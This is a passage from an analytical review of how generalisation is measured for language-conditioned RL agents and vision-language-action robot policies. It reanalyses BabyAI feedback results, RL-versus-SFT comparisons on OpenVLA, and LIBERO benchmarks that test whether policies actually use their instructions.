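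The baseline agents were probably not making good use of their instructions, since agents scored higher without them. Training on random behaviour makes this likely, because the actions in most recordings have little to do with the instruction. Feedback was more useful than the instruction to these agents, but the gain of 4.96 points might not hold for agents that had learned to follow instructions well.

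### How the overall figure weights the levels

The "All levels" row is the ordinary mean of the eight level rows in the ID results, but not in the OOD results. When McCallum and colleagues added both kinds of feedback to the instruction, the published overall gain was 2.41 points, while the equal-weight mean of the eight levels is about 2.56. For the two comparisons in the table above, the published figures are −2.15 and +1.93, while the equal-weight means are about −2.27 and +2.26. The paper gives no formula to explain the difference.

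The weights can be estimated from the results. Weighting the eight levels by 3, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, in the order the paper lists them, gives means within 0.05 points of the published OOD figures. These weights look like the number of held-out conditions on each level. Since every condition has 128 seeds, pooling all the test episodes would produce these weights, and the overall figure would be an episode-weighted mean over 25 level-condition pairs. The weights are inferred, and others might also fit.

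If it is correct, a level with four held-out conditions counts twice as much as a level with two, but this has little effect on these results. Suppose GoToLocal and GoToObj each have three of the 25 parts, as "go to" levels with three held-out conditions would. Removing GoToLocal then changes the average gain from Task Feedback to +0.84, and removing GoToObj changes the average gain from Rule Feedback to −1.04. The signs change as they do with equal weights, so the conclusion that one level decides the sign of each average doesn't depend on knowing the exact formula.

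The weights matter more when comparing ID and OOD scores, because the two "All levels" rows appear to weight the levels differently, as DAIL's "All" rows do. Averaging the eight rows with equal weights in both conditions would avoid this problem when calculating an extra OOD gain from this study.

### What two separate breakdowns leave out

McCallum and colleagues also report results by shift type, averaged over levels. A reader can look up the gain on GoToLocal and the gain with a new room size, but not the gain on GoToLocal with a new room size. The loss of 24.07 points might be spread evenly over that level's tests or come almost entirely from one.

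Two one-way breakdowns can't settle this, even when both are complete. The following invented gains show two quite different methods.

| Level | Method A, new object | Method A, new room size | Method B, new object | Method B, new room size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | +5 | +5 | +20 | −10 |
| Put next | +5 | +5 | −10 | +20 |

Both methods gain an average of 5 points on each level and 5 points under each shift type, so their published breakdowns would be identical. But Method A helps a little in every combination of level and shift type, while Method B does harm in half of them and would be a poor choice for someone who needs an agent to find objects in rooms of a new size.

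The problem grows with the size of the table. Eight level averages and five shift averages give at most 12 independent numbers, because both sets imply the same overall mean. If there are 25 cells, at least 13 quantities remain undetermined. Publishing the 25 scores for each variant would have taken about as much space as one of the existing tables.

The gaps in the design also make the "relative goal location" result harder to interpret, because it comes only from levels with location words, while the starting position result comes from a wider set. If the gain is lower for location than for starting position, the cause may be phrases such as "on your right" or something else that makes those levels hard. It would be fairer to compare the location result with ID results on the same levels.

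Even then, a high score would not prove that the agent understood the words. *FOSSIL* points out that in the original BabyAI, some episodes on a level with location words can be solved without them. If a room contains only one blue key, an agent told to pick up the blue key on its right can ignore the location. The same is true of several other skills that BabyAI's levels are supposed to test, including maze navigation and unlocking doors. Results by level show where a method gains or loses, but a level's name does not reliably indicate the skill involved.

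### Language feedback since 2023

*FOSSIL* reports its main results by shift type, and its overall score is the mean of the scores for the six types, up to rounding. It also compares language feedback with rewards given about as often. The agents in the table trained on a mixture of good and flawed recordings, and those with feedback also learned to predict the feedback they would receive next. Each score is an average over five training runs and 128 episodes per test task.

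| Shift type | No feedback (%) | Rewards (%) | Language (%) | Language minus rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour-shape pair | 15.1 | 69.4 | 69.7 | +0.3 |
| New colour | 14.1 | 68.8 | 69.1 | +0.3 |
| New location word | 2.8 | 21.3 | 14.6 | −6.7 |
| Longer sequence of instructions | 44.4 | 71.9 | 66.1 | −5.8 |
| More complex layout | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.2 | −0.8 |
| More obstacles | 83.1 | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
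| All | 39.1 | 66.2 | 64.1 | −2.1 |

Language feedback trails reward feedback by about two points overall, and nearly all of that gap comes from two types of shift, new location words and longer instructions. Across the other four types, the average difference rounds to 0.0. A designer who expects either of the first two shifts has some reason to prefer rewards, but one who expects new colours or more obstacles can choose whichever kind of feedback is easier to produce.

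McCallum and colleagues suggest that the agents struggle to connect spatial words with what they see, and that language feedback on unseen locations therefore "hinders more than it helps". The table supports the first claim better than the second, because agents with language feedback did worse than agents with rewards but still succeeded in 14.6% of episodes, against 2.8% without feedback. The choice of levels is unlikely to explain the low score, although it might have in the 2023 study, because the location and colour tests used the same kinds of task.

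Language feedback raised the overall score by 25 points compared with no feedback. The gains ranged from 2.8 points with more obstacles to 55 points with new colours. They don't show whether feedback helps more with unfamiliar instructions than with unfamiliar surroundings, because the two sets of tests differed in other ways. The tests of new instructions used feedback about the task, while the tests of new layouts and obstacles used feedback about actions that had no effect. The agents in the layout and obstacle tests also trained on about three times as many recordings, and their baseline scores of 75% and 83% left much less room for improvement.

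The breakdown by level does not separate the types of shift. The main table does, but each of its columns pools several tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object next to another, so it would not show a loss on just one task.

Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also extended the Decision Transformer with language. They gave agents comments on their last action and advice on the next one. Average performance over four benchmarks rose from 37.95% without language to 47.81% with comments from fixed templates, and to 57.95% when GPT-4 reworded the templates in many ways. An expert program with access to the true state of the environment provided the advice, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent the correct action, which Task Feedback in the 2023 study did not do.

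Robotics researchers have since replaced hand-written rules with comments from large models. In *LaGEA* (2025), for example, a small vision-language model comments on a simulated robot's attempts at tasks with sparse rewards. The paper reports faster learning and more robust policies.

Adding comments to a robot's instruction can considerably lower its success rate if the policy has never learned to use them. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy whose movements were pushed off course by a random amount that stayed constant within each episode. The policy succeeded in 42% of episodes, but in only 16% when they appended corrections such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction. Success rose to 84% after they trained the part of the policy that produces movements to read the corrections as a separate input. The result in the 2023 study also depended on how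 feedback entered the model, but those agents had seen feedback in training, so the loss on GoToLocal must have a different cause.

It is less clear whether feedback still helps once it stops. The 2023 abstract reports that agents can benefit from feedback available only in training. In *FOSSIL*, however, performance collapsed when agents trained with language feedback no longer received it at test time. Agents that also received rewards and learned to predict the feedback kept 70% to 80% of their original performance. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in language models. When a model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique after the first, its second attempt improved but its first hardly changed. The first attempt improved when the model was trained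 to produce its corrected answers straight away or to predict the critique.

In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write that it remains unclear when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient or policies better. The BabyAI results suggest that the answer depends on both the task and the type of shift. An experiment to answer the question would need to report results for every combination of task and shift.

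## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning in robot policies

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested a simulated robot arm that puts an object on a plate, and scored each type of shift separately. They compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate demonstrations, as ways of adapting a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) to the task. They report in the abstract that RL generalises better than SFT to changes in semantics and execution, with "comparable visual robustness". Their tables support the claim about execution under every common measure, but whether they support the claim about vision depends on the measure.

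### Fifteen tests of one task

In each training episode, one of 16 objects and a yellow plate lie at random positions within a rectangle on one of 16 tables. The instruction always has the form "put [object] on [receptacle]". At every step, the model, OpenVLA, receives a camera image and the instruction and outputs a small movement of the gripper. OpenVLA learned from 140 demonstrations before the main training.

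The SFT demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues trained on sets of up to 64,000 demonstrations and found that success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used a model trained on that many as the SFT baseline. For RL they chose PPO, which did better than GRPO and DPO, two algorithms taken from language-model training. Like other reinforcement learning, PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It also limits the size of each update, so that the policy stays close to the one that made the attempts. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

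The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Group | Test | SFT (%) | RL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | 15.7 |
| Vision | New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 12.5 |
| Vision | Faint changing texture on the objects and arm | 71.9 | 83.3 | 11.4 |
| Vision | Strong changing texture on the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 7.3 |
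| Vision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 70.8 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Vision | Strong pattern over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 16.2 |
| Semantics | New object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| Semantics | New receptacle | 61.5 | 75.0 | 13.5 |
| Semantics | New wording | 67.2 | 89.1 | 21.9 |
| Semantics | Two familiar objects | 61.5 | 75.0 | 13.5 |
| Semantics | Two new objects | 29.7 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Semantics | An extra, unused receptacle | 67.2 | 81.2 | 14.0 |
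| Semantics | Two new receptacles | 45.8 | 59.9 | 14.1 |
| Execution | New positions of object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 | 23.9 |
| Execution | New starting pose of the robot | 33.9 | 79.7 | 45.8 |
| Execution | Object moves during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 | 45.9 |

RL scored higher than SFT on every test. It averaged 75.1% over the 15 tests, against 54.6% for SFT, a gain of 20.6 points. Weighting the three groups of tests equally raises the gain to 23.2 points, because the execution tests then count for a third of the average instead of a fifth.

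The gains vary even within the semantics group. One of its seven tests uses only familiar objects, and its scene differs from training only in having two of them on the table instead of one. On that test and the three tests with new or extra receptacles, RL gained about 14 points, slightly less than in training conditions. Its gains on new objects and new wording ranged from 22 to 28 points.

### How the measure decides the verdict

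The next table applies the measures from the comparison of methods to each group.

| Measure | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT success | 64.2% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| RL success | 76.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| Gain of RL over SFT | 12.4 points | 18.7 points | 38.5 points |
| Extra OOD gain | −3.3 points | +3.0 points | +22.8 points |
| Relative drop, SFT | −18% | −31% | −49% |
| Relative drop, RL | −18% | −22% | −17% |

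Under visual shifts, RL's success rate is 12 points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning, but both methods lose 18% of their in-distribution score. Liu and colleagues report both measures, and the word "comparable" fits only the relative drops. RL is still the better choice for a room with an unfamiliar table, where it succeeded in 84% of episodes against 72% for supervised fine-tuning. However, these results give no evidence that RL teaches the model to cope with visual change, because RL helped slightly more when nothing had changed.

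On semantics, RL's relative drop is more than 8 percentage points smaller than SFT's, while its extra OOD gain is only 3 points. The two measures differ because SFT starts from a lower ID score, so the same loss in points is a larger share of that score.

All the measures agree on execution, and a ceiling on the ID test can't explain the result. Even if RL had scored 100% in training conditions, its gain there would have been 21.9 points, which is 16.6 points less than its OOD gain on execution.

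### Repetitions with the same model

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the PPO and SFT training with the original environments and code. Their PPO results were close to the published ones, but their SFT baseline was stronger, reaching 82% on the ID test and 62% on the OOD tests. They trained it on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopped after 7,500 steps instead of 60,000. SFT can therefore do better than the plateau at 16,000 demonstrations suggested.

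Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior*, also ran both methods, with 16,000 new demonstrations. They quote the original study's SFT scores as 88.5% on the ID test and 74.0% on vision, but that study's tables give 78.1% and 64.2%. The RL scores match, and the source of the SFT discrepancy is unclear. The higher SFT scores fit the original paper's text better, since it describes RL and SFT as performing comparably in training conditions. The table shows RL's gains in points for each set of results.

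| Results | ID | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, from their tables | 15.7 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 38.5 |
| The same RL scores, with the higher SFT scores | 5.3 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 32.1 |
| Poyarkov and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 15 | 36 |
| Niu and colleagues, own runs | 17.8 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 45.4 |

The gain on execution is large in every row, exceeding the ID gain by 23 to 28 points. The semantics gain exceeds the ID gain by only 3 to 6 points, so a formal test would be needed to establish that the two gains differ. The 12-point gain on vision was not repeated in the other results, where the gain is 2 to 4 points, so "comparable" describes the success rates in those results as well as the drops. The rows are not independent evidence, since all of them use OpenVLA and the same family of simulated tests. Poyarkov and colleagues used 64 episodes per test and at most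 two training runs for most methods, so their 2-point gain on vision could easily be due to chance.

The papers also average their OOD scores differently. The overall figures of Poyarkov and colleagues match an average that weights all 15 tests equally, while those of Niu and colleagues match an average of the three group scores. RL's overall gain in the first study is 15 points, but it would be about 18 with the second study's weights. The weights have little effect on PPO's published averages of 77% and 82%, because its group scores are close together.

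In another comparison by Poyarkov and colleagues, an overall figure hides a loss. They compared PPO started from their finished SFT model with ordinary PPO, both after a million simulator steps.

| Method after one million steps | ID (%) | Vision (%) | Semantics (%) | Execution (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| PPO started from the SFT model | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 | 69 |
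| PPO with a penalty for departing from the SFT model | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 77 |

Starting from the SFT model raised the OOD average by 5 points but lowered success on execution by 16. A team that looked only at the average would adopt this change, and its robots would cope worse with moved objects and unfamiliar starting poses. The penalty in the last row keeps the policy close to the SFT model early in training and then fades. PPO with this penalty reached the same OOD average in one million steps as ordinary PPO did in two million.

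### Why the gap is largest on execution

Liu and colleagues attribute the execution result to the range of situations the two policies met in training. They plotted the gripper's movements and found that the RL policy covered a wider area and more gripper angles, while the SFT policy stayed near the planner's paths. The planner's demonstrations also give little practice in recovering from mistakes. If the SFT policy drifts off the path, it reaches a state it has not learned to handle, and its next error may take it further away. The RL policy misses some grasps during training and earns a reward if it recovers.

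The grasp rates in their tables fit this account. When the object moved during the episode, the SFT policy grasped it in 57% of episodes and the RL policy in 89%. With a new starting pose, the rates were 65% and 92%. In the videos they describe, the SFT policy carried on despite errors in its position, while the RL policy went back for the object.

With new objects, the policies failed later in the task. The SFT policy grasped the single new object in 82% of episodes and the RL policy in 88%, but they completed the task in only 45% and 71%. Liu and colleagues suggest that RL learns to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object. However, better grasping can explain only a small part of the 26-point gap in task completion, because the grasp rates differed by only 6 points. In one of their examples, which fits these results better, the SFT policy kept trying to grasp an object it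 was already holding and never moved on to the plate.

If grasping had been the measure of success, RL's mean gain would have been 4 points on vision, 6 on semantics and 22 on execution. RL would still have a large gain on execution but would no longer seem much better on semantics. As with partial credit in the household and BabyAI tests, the choice of what to score can change both the size of an effect and which types of shift show it.

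Niu and colleagues later observed that SFT gives nearly all the probability to one exact movement, although slightly different movements would usually work as well. Adding a training term that spreads the probability smoothly over neighbouring movements raised SFT's success by 11.7 points on the ID test but by only 4.4 points on execution, to 44.8%. Tolerance of small differences in movement therefore does not seem to be the main thing SFT lacks. With PPO, which already scored 85.8% on execution, the same term added about 7 points.

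Practice in the simulator does not guarantee much improvement either. Poyarkov and colleagues trained a policy with RL for a million steps, starting from their SFT model, but its success on execution rose only from 46% to 51%. They suggest that a model becomes harder to change once it has closely fitted the demonstrations. The policy may also keep practising near the planner's paths, which would support the original explanation. A direct test of that explanation would be to train an SFT model on demonstrations that cover as many situations as the RL policy met, including recoveries from failed grasps.

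*RLinf-VLA* (2025), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, reports scores for OpenVLA before and after PPO. Success rose from 39% to 82% on vision, from 36% to 78% on semantics and from 42% to 85% on execution. The gain over the starting model was 42 or 43 points in all three groups, so PPO did not favour execution as it did in the comparison with SFT. The starting model's 42% on execution is also close to the 40% to 46% that SFT models reached in the comparisons above. The starting models may not be identical, but the figures suggest that RL's advantage over SFT on execution is large mainly because more demonstrations from a planner helped so little there.

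### Other models, other profiles

The pattern changes with other VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at a time instead of one. After PPO training in *RLinf-VLA*, it succeeded in 92% of episodes on vision, 65% on semantics and 74% on execution. Its score was 10 points higher than PPO-trained OpenVLA's on vision, but about 12 to 14 points lower on the other two groups. In the runs by Niu and colleagues, PPO-trained OpenVLA-OFT scored 85%, 49% and 56%. The groups rank in the same order in both sets of runs, but the execution scores differ by 18 points. A model's name and training algorithm are therefore not enough to predict its score.

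PPO's advantage over GRPO held for both models. For OpenVLA, it was between 5 and 8 points in each group. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was 7 points on vision, 19 on semantics and 29 on execution, so someone who cares about execution has much more reason to choose PPO than someone who cares about vision.

*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies PPO to π0 and π0.5, models that produce movements by gradually refining random noise. Its two versions of the method, Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise, differ in how they add the randomness needed for exploration. Each model first learned from 16,384 planner demonstrations through SFT and then continued with RL, so SFT is the starting point here and not a rival method. The table shows π0.5 with Flow-SDE.

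| | ID | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 40.1% | 40.2% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| After SFT and RL | 90.9% | 68.0% | 34.5% | 45.4% |
| Gain | 50.8 points | 27.8 points | 17.9 points | 23.0 points |
| Extra OOD gain | | −23.0 points | −32.9 points | −27.8 points |
| Increase relative to SFT | 127% | 69% | 108% | 103% |

RL roughly doubled success rates under semantic and execution shifts, but its gain in percentage points was far larger in training conditions than under any group of shifts. Its gain under execution shifts was 28 points smaller than in training conditions, whereas in the OpenVLA comparisons it was at least 23 points larger. Chen and colleagues froze the vision-language part of the model during RL, which they think limited RL's gains under vision shifts. Their SFT baseline was also much weaker than OpenVLA's, which left RL more room to improve in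 training conditions.

The paper's overall OOD score is the mean of the three groups' scores and excludes the ID score. For Flow-SDE it rose from 26.4% to 49.3%, a relative increase of 87%. Chen and colleagues describe the increases under shift as "notably comparable" to those in training conditions, citing 126.7% for ID and 102.3% for OOD, but the ID figure is for Flow-SDE and the OOD figure is for Flow-Noise. The ID and OOD increases were 127% and 87% for Flow-SDE, and 124% and 102% for Flow-Noise. In an earlier version of the paper, with somewhat different results, they measured gains in percentage points and called them "limited" under shift. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only one will be misled about the other measure.

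Chen and colleagues group the tests slightly differently from the original study. They report 12 tests instead of 15, leaving out the new starting pose, on which RL had gained 46 points over SFT, and they count new wording as a visual test instead of a semantic one. Moving the wording test in the original results would raise RL's gain on vision from 12.4 to 14.0 points and lower its gain on semantics from 18.7 to 18.2, so this change alone has little effect. Chen and colleagues also describe training on 17 receptacles, whereas the original policy trained with one plate, so the same test scene can be closer to their models' training data.

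Results on single tests varied even more than results on groups of tests. When the object moved during the episode, Flow-Noise raised π0's success from 9.6% to 10.9% and π0.5's from 13.5% to 54.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that π0 does worse on the execution tests because it also receives the robot's joint angles and overfits to them. The average gain over the two models is about 21 points, but π0 gained 1.3 points and π0.5 gained 41.2.

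### Newer methods on the same groups

Researchers now use these tests to evaluate other training methods, and separate results for each type of shift show where a method helps. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) aims to stop SFT from damaging what a model has already learned about images by keeping its internal image features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model during training. With 1,400 demonstrations and 13 of the tests, this raised mean success by 6 points on vision, 7 on semantics and 5 on execution.

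They describe the improvement as consistent across all three groups, but the execution gain comes mainly from one test. Success rose by 15 points with new positions and by 4 with a new starting pose, and fell by 3 when the object moved during the episode. The fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that better image features helped the robot react to a moving object. Freezing the model's own image encoder during SFT didn't help either, leaving success at 5% or lower on every test.

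An average can hide trade-offs between types of shift, as two settings of the smoothing method by Niu and colleagues show. SFT scored 77.5% on vision and 49.1% on execution with a weaker smoothing term, and 81.7% and 44.8% with a stronger one, yet the OOD averages were nearly identical at 63.2% and 63.3%. The better choice depends on whether a team expects changes in appearance or in position. With the stronger setting, SFT beat ordinary PPO by 1.6 points on vision but trailed it by 41 points on execution.

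Papers on newer RL methods also use versions of this benchmark. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), which trains policies to find several ways to complete a task, divides 13 tests into visual-language, semantic and execution groups. *WCM* (2026) reports outperforming standard PPO in both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests by better estimating how promising a situation is. Papers differ in how many tests they use and how they group them, so their published averages are not directly comparable.

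### Beyond simulated pick-and-place

All 15 original tests involve moving an object onto a receptacle, so they don't test whether RL helps with a new kind of task. Chen and colleagues tested this on other benchmarks. In CALVIN, where a robot must complete five instructions in a row, they trained in three simulated rooms and tested in a fourth with different textures, lighting and layout. RL raised the share of complete sequences from 61.3% to 79.1%. Training with RL in the test room gave 87.0%, so much of the improvement carried over to the new room.

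After SFT, a policy was trained with RL on 45 MetaWorld tasks and tested on five others. Success on the training tasks rose steadily, but success on the new ones fluctuated without a stable gain. The policy kept the ability it had gained from SFT, but RL did not reliably add to it. The finding that RL improves execution in familiar tasks is therefore not evidence that it teaches robots new ones.

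Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations are another limitation. They came from a motion planner, which produces regular movements, and the team removed about a third of its actions because the arm barely moved in them. People who operate a robot by hand vary more and sometimes correct their mistakes. SFT on recordings of people might do better on execution, which would shrink the gap with RL that was most consistent across the repetitions.

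Evidence from physical robots is limited. Niu and colleagues trained OpenVLA by SFT on 150 demonstrations with a real arm. It succeeded in 19 of 30 trials under normal conditions, in 7 of 30 when either the object or the arm started in a new pose, and in 1 of 30 when the target box had moved. SFT's weakness on execution therefore also appears outside simulation, but this experiment had no RL policy for comparison. Chen and colleagues compared SFT and RL, using 20 demonstrations and RL in a simulator built to look like the real scene. On the physical robot, the SFT policy never completed the task and the RL policy succeeded in 40% of trials. They tested one pick-and-place task and did not report results by type of shift.

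## Changed instructions, and whether the agent uses them

An agent that ignores its instructions performs just as well when someone rewords them. It therefore looks robust to language, and its score on the reworded instructions raises its average on any out-of-distribution test that counts new wording as a type of shift. A test can detect that an agent ignores its instructions only if the same scene allows more than one task.

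### One possible task, then two

Suppose a table holds a ball, a box and a plate, and every instruction asks a robot to put the ball in the box. Robot R reads the instruction but misunderstands some unfamiliar sentences. Robot B ignores it and always puts the ball in the box. If half of the instructions instead ask for the ball to go on the plate, robot R does as well as before, while robot B is right only half the time. The numbers below are invented.

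| Tasks in the scene | Robot | Original wording | New wording | Moved camera | Mean of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | R, reads | 90% | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| One | B, ignores | 90% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Two | R, reads | 90% | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Two | B, ignores | 45% | 45% | 25% | 35% |

With one task, robot B has the better OOD average because it ignores the instruction and so can't misread it. With two, its average is far lower, but its score still doesn't drop when the wording changes. The generalisation gap therefore doesn't reveal the problem in either case, and only the absolute score can. If k tasks are equally common in a scene, an agent that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of episodes.

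Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the same limit in terms of information:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the actions a share once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. It is 0 bits when each scene has one task, 1 bit with two equally likely tasks and 3.3 bits with ten. People who record robot demonstrations often repeat one task in one scene. The right side is then almost zero, so a policy gains almost nothing in training from using the instruction.

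### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model with the instruction hidden to measure how well a policy can perform without language. On 24 tabletop tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, it succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version.

They repeated the test on LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) uses the task files to work out what language adds in each suite. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, while each Object task has its own. In Spatial, the robot must always put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the arrangement differs between tasks, so a policy can memorise which bowl to take. The ten Long tasks cover nine scenes. The last column of the table comes from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*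 (2026), which gave the model π0 only a generic command such as "do something".

| Suite | Ordinary model (%) | Trained without instructions (%) | π0 with a generic command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 29.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 43.4 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 30.2 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 96.5 | 71.4 | 26.3 |

The scores without instructions are close to the maximum possible for a policy that never receives any. Such a policy can complete at most one task in ten on Goal and about nine in ten on Long, where two tasks share a scene. Its mean of 71.4% looks respectable given that it has no instructions.

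π0 did much worse with the generic command, even on Object, where a policy can do almost everything without language. It had learned with proper instructions, and a strange one may have disrupted it whether or not it understood the usual ones. Training without instructions shows how much a benchmark requires language. Removing the instruction from a finished policy shows how much that policy depends on the text, but a fall in its score is not proof of understanding.

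The same paper's steering method raised π0's mean success rate under generic commands from 26% to 62.5%. On Goal, success rose only from 2.2% to 5.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from suites where the robot can infer the task from the scene. The robot got better at performing the usual task for a scene, which helps only when the user wants that task.

In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on recordings of physical robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The policy without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary version, and succeeded in almost no test episodes. They call the two errors comparable, even though the first is about 60% higher. The ordinary version scored 55.2% in SimplerEnv, so it clearly did not behave like the version without instructions, although they argue that standard models often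 ignore language. Their own training method, which rewards the policy when its internal action features help to predict the instruction, raised the ordinary version's score to 66.5%.

### LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO and the replies

*LIBERO-Plus* changes the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. For the language tests, a language model rewrites the instruction to add irrelevant chatter, require more reasoning, or replace names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. The table shows four of the policies it tested.

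| Shift type | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | RIPT-VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 91.6 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
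| Total | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |

RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT further trained by reinforcement learning, scored no higher than OpenVLA-OFT under any shift, including changes in wording.

Rewording the instructions looks like one of the milder shifts. In a preliminary comparison of ten policies, it lowered success by 25 points on average, while new camera viewpoints lowered it by 62. Even a policy given no instructions would do well on this part of the benchmark. If Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions kept its score on each suite, it would succeed in about 70% of the 1,537 wording tests, well ahead of π0. The real figure would probably be lower, because the benchmark leaves out tests that most policies passed.

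Two further experiments tested whether policies were using the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the original one. When the instruction and the goal were both changed to a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one example, the instruction was to fetch the butter, but the robot fetched the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

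The abstract's conclusion that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is too strong. Rewording would not affect a policy that completely ignored instructions, but in the preliminary comparison it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 16 points and OpenVLA's by 50. The paper also reports that a blank instruction caused a significant loss only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the design of the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies which of ten tasks the robot should do. *DeRail* (2026) removed the instruction from five policies that normally succeed in 94% to 98% of episodes. Their success rates fell to between 1.6% and 12.8% on Goal, while several remained substantial elsewhere.

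*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave policies an instruction that conflicted with the scene's usual task. Over 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, it compared suites where the instruction is the only clue to the task with suites where it is redundant. A second policy, π0.5, did not disregard the instruction on the Object suite, so the paper attributes the neglect of language to how a policy is trained rather than to robot manipulation in general.

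In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. The policies scored above 90% on ordinary LIBERO but nearly always failed when positions or tasks changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of Goal episodes with new positions, where the other two scored zero. In a demonstration, a robot given the instruction "xxx" still put the salad dressing in the basket. It also reached for the bottle's usual place after the researchers had removed the bottle.

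Zhou and colleagues call the policies' stability under new wording "illusory robustness", because it comes from memorised movements. But they also describe severe sensitivity to slight paraphrases in their introduction. These findings can both be true of different policies and suites, which is a reason to report wording scores by suite. The salad dressing task also comes from the Object suite, where a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction.

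Newer policies score higher, but it is still unclear whether they use the instructions. The policy in *RoboSeed* succeeded in 84% of wording tests, 66% of camera tests and 61% of tests with a new starting pose. *RoboSeed* warns that this does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets the instruction first, so a high wording score reflects how well the planner handles new phrasing, which never reaches the part that produces movements.

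### Tests that need the instruction

A language-blind control is easy to add to an existing test. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) starts the robot and the scene in the same state and changes only the text, either replacing the nouns or substituting a random sentence. An instruction for a different task that is possible in the same scene is more informative, because researchers can check which task the robot carries out. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) builds a benchmark from such instructions in LIBERO scenes. It records both success and how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, which helps researchers distinguish choosing the wrong object from dropping the right one.

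Designers can also make the instruction necessary from the start. *MESA* (2026) does this by varying the objects and their positions widely between episodes. When π0.5 received a random instruction from the benchmark, its success rate fell substantially, and it succeeded only when it guessed the correct instruction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-WAM*, built a test of this kind for a physical robot. Its 11 tasks share objects and movements. The robot hands over a food item in four tasks, puts an item in a box or on a plate in five, sorts objects in one and wipes the table in one. The changed-scene test keeps the training instructions but adds distracting objects, and the changed-instruction test keeps the scene but rewords the request. Some new wordings resemble those of other tasks. For example, the new request for the egg, "pick up the egg and pass it to me", starts like an instruction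 to put the egg on the plate.

Each policy attempted each task ten times in each condition, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. Fast-WAM learns to predict future video during training but skips that step when it controls the robot. JEPA-WAM adds pictures of the finished task, which an image generator produces from the instruction.

| Condition | π0 (%) | Fast-WAM (%) | JEPA-WAM (%) | JEPA-WAM's gain over Fast-WAM (points) |
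|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30.0 | 77.3 | 87.3 | 10.0 |
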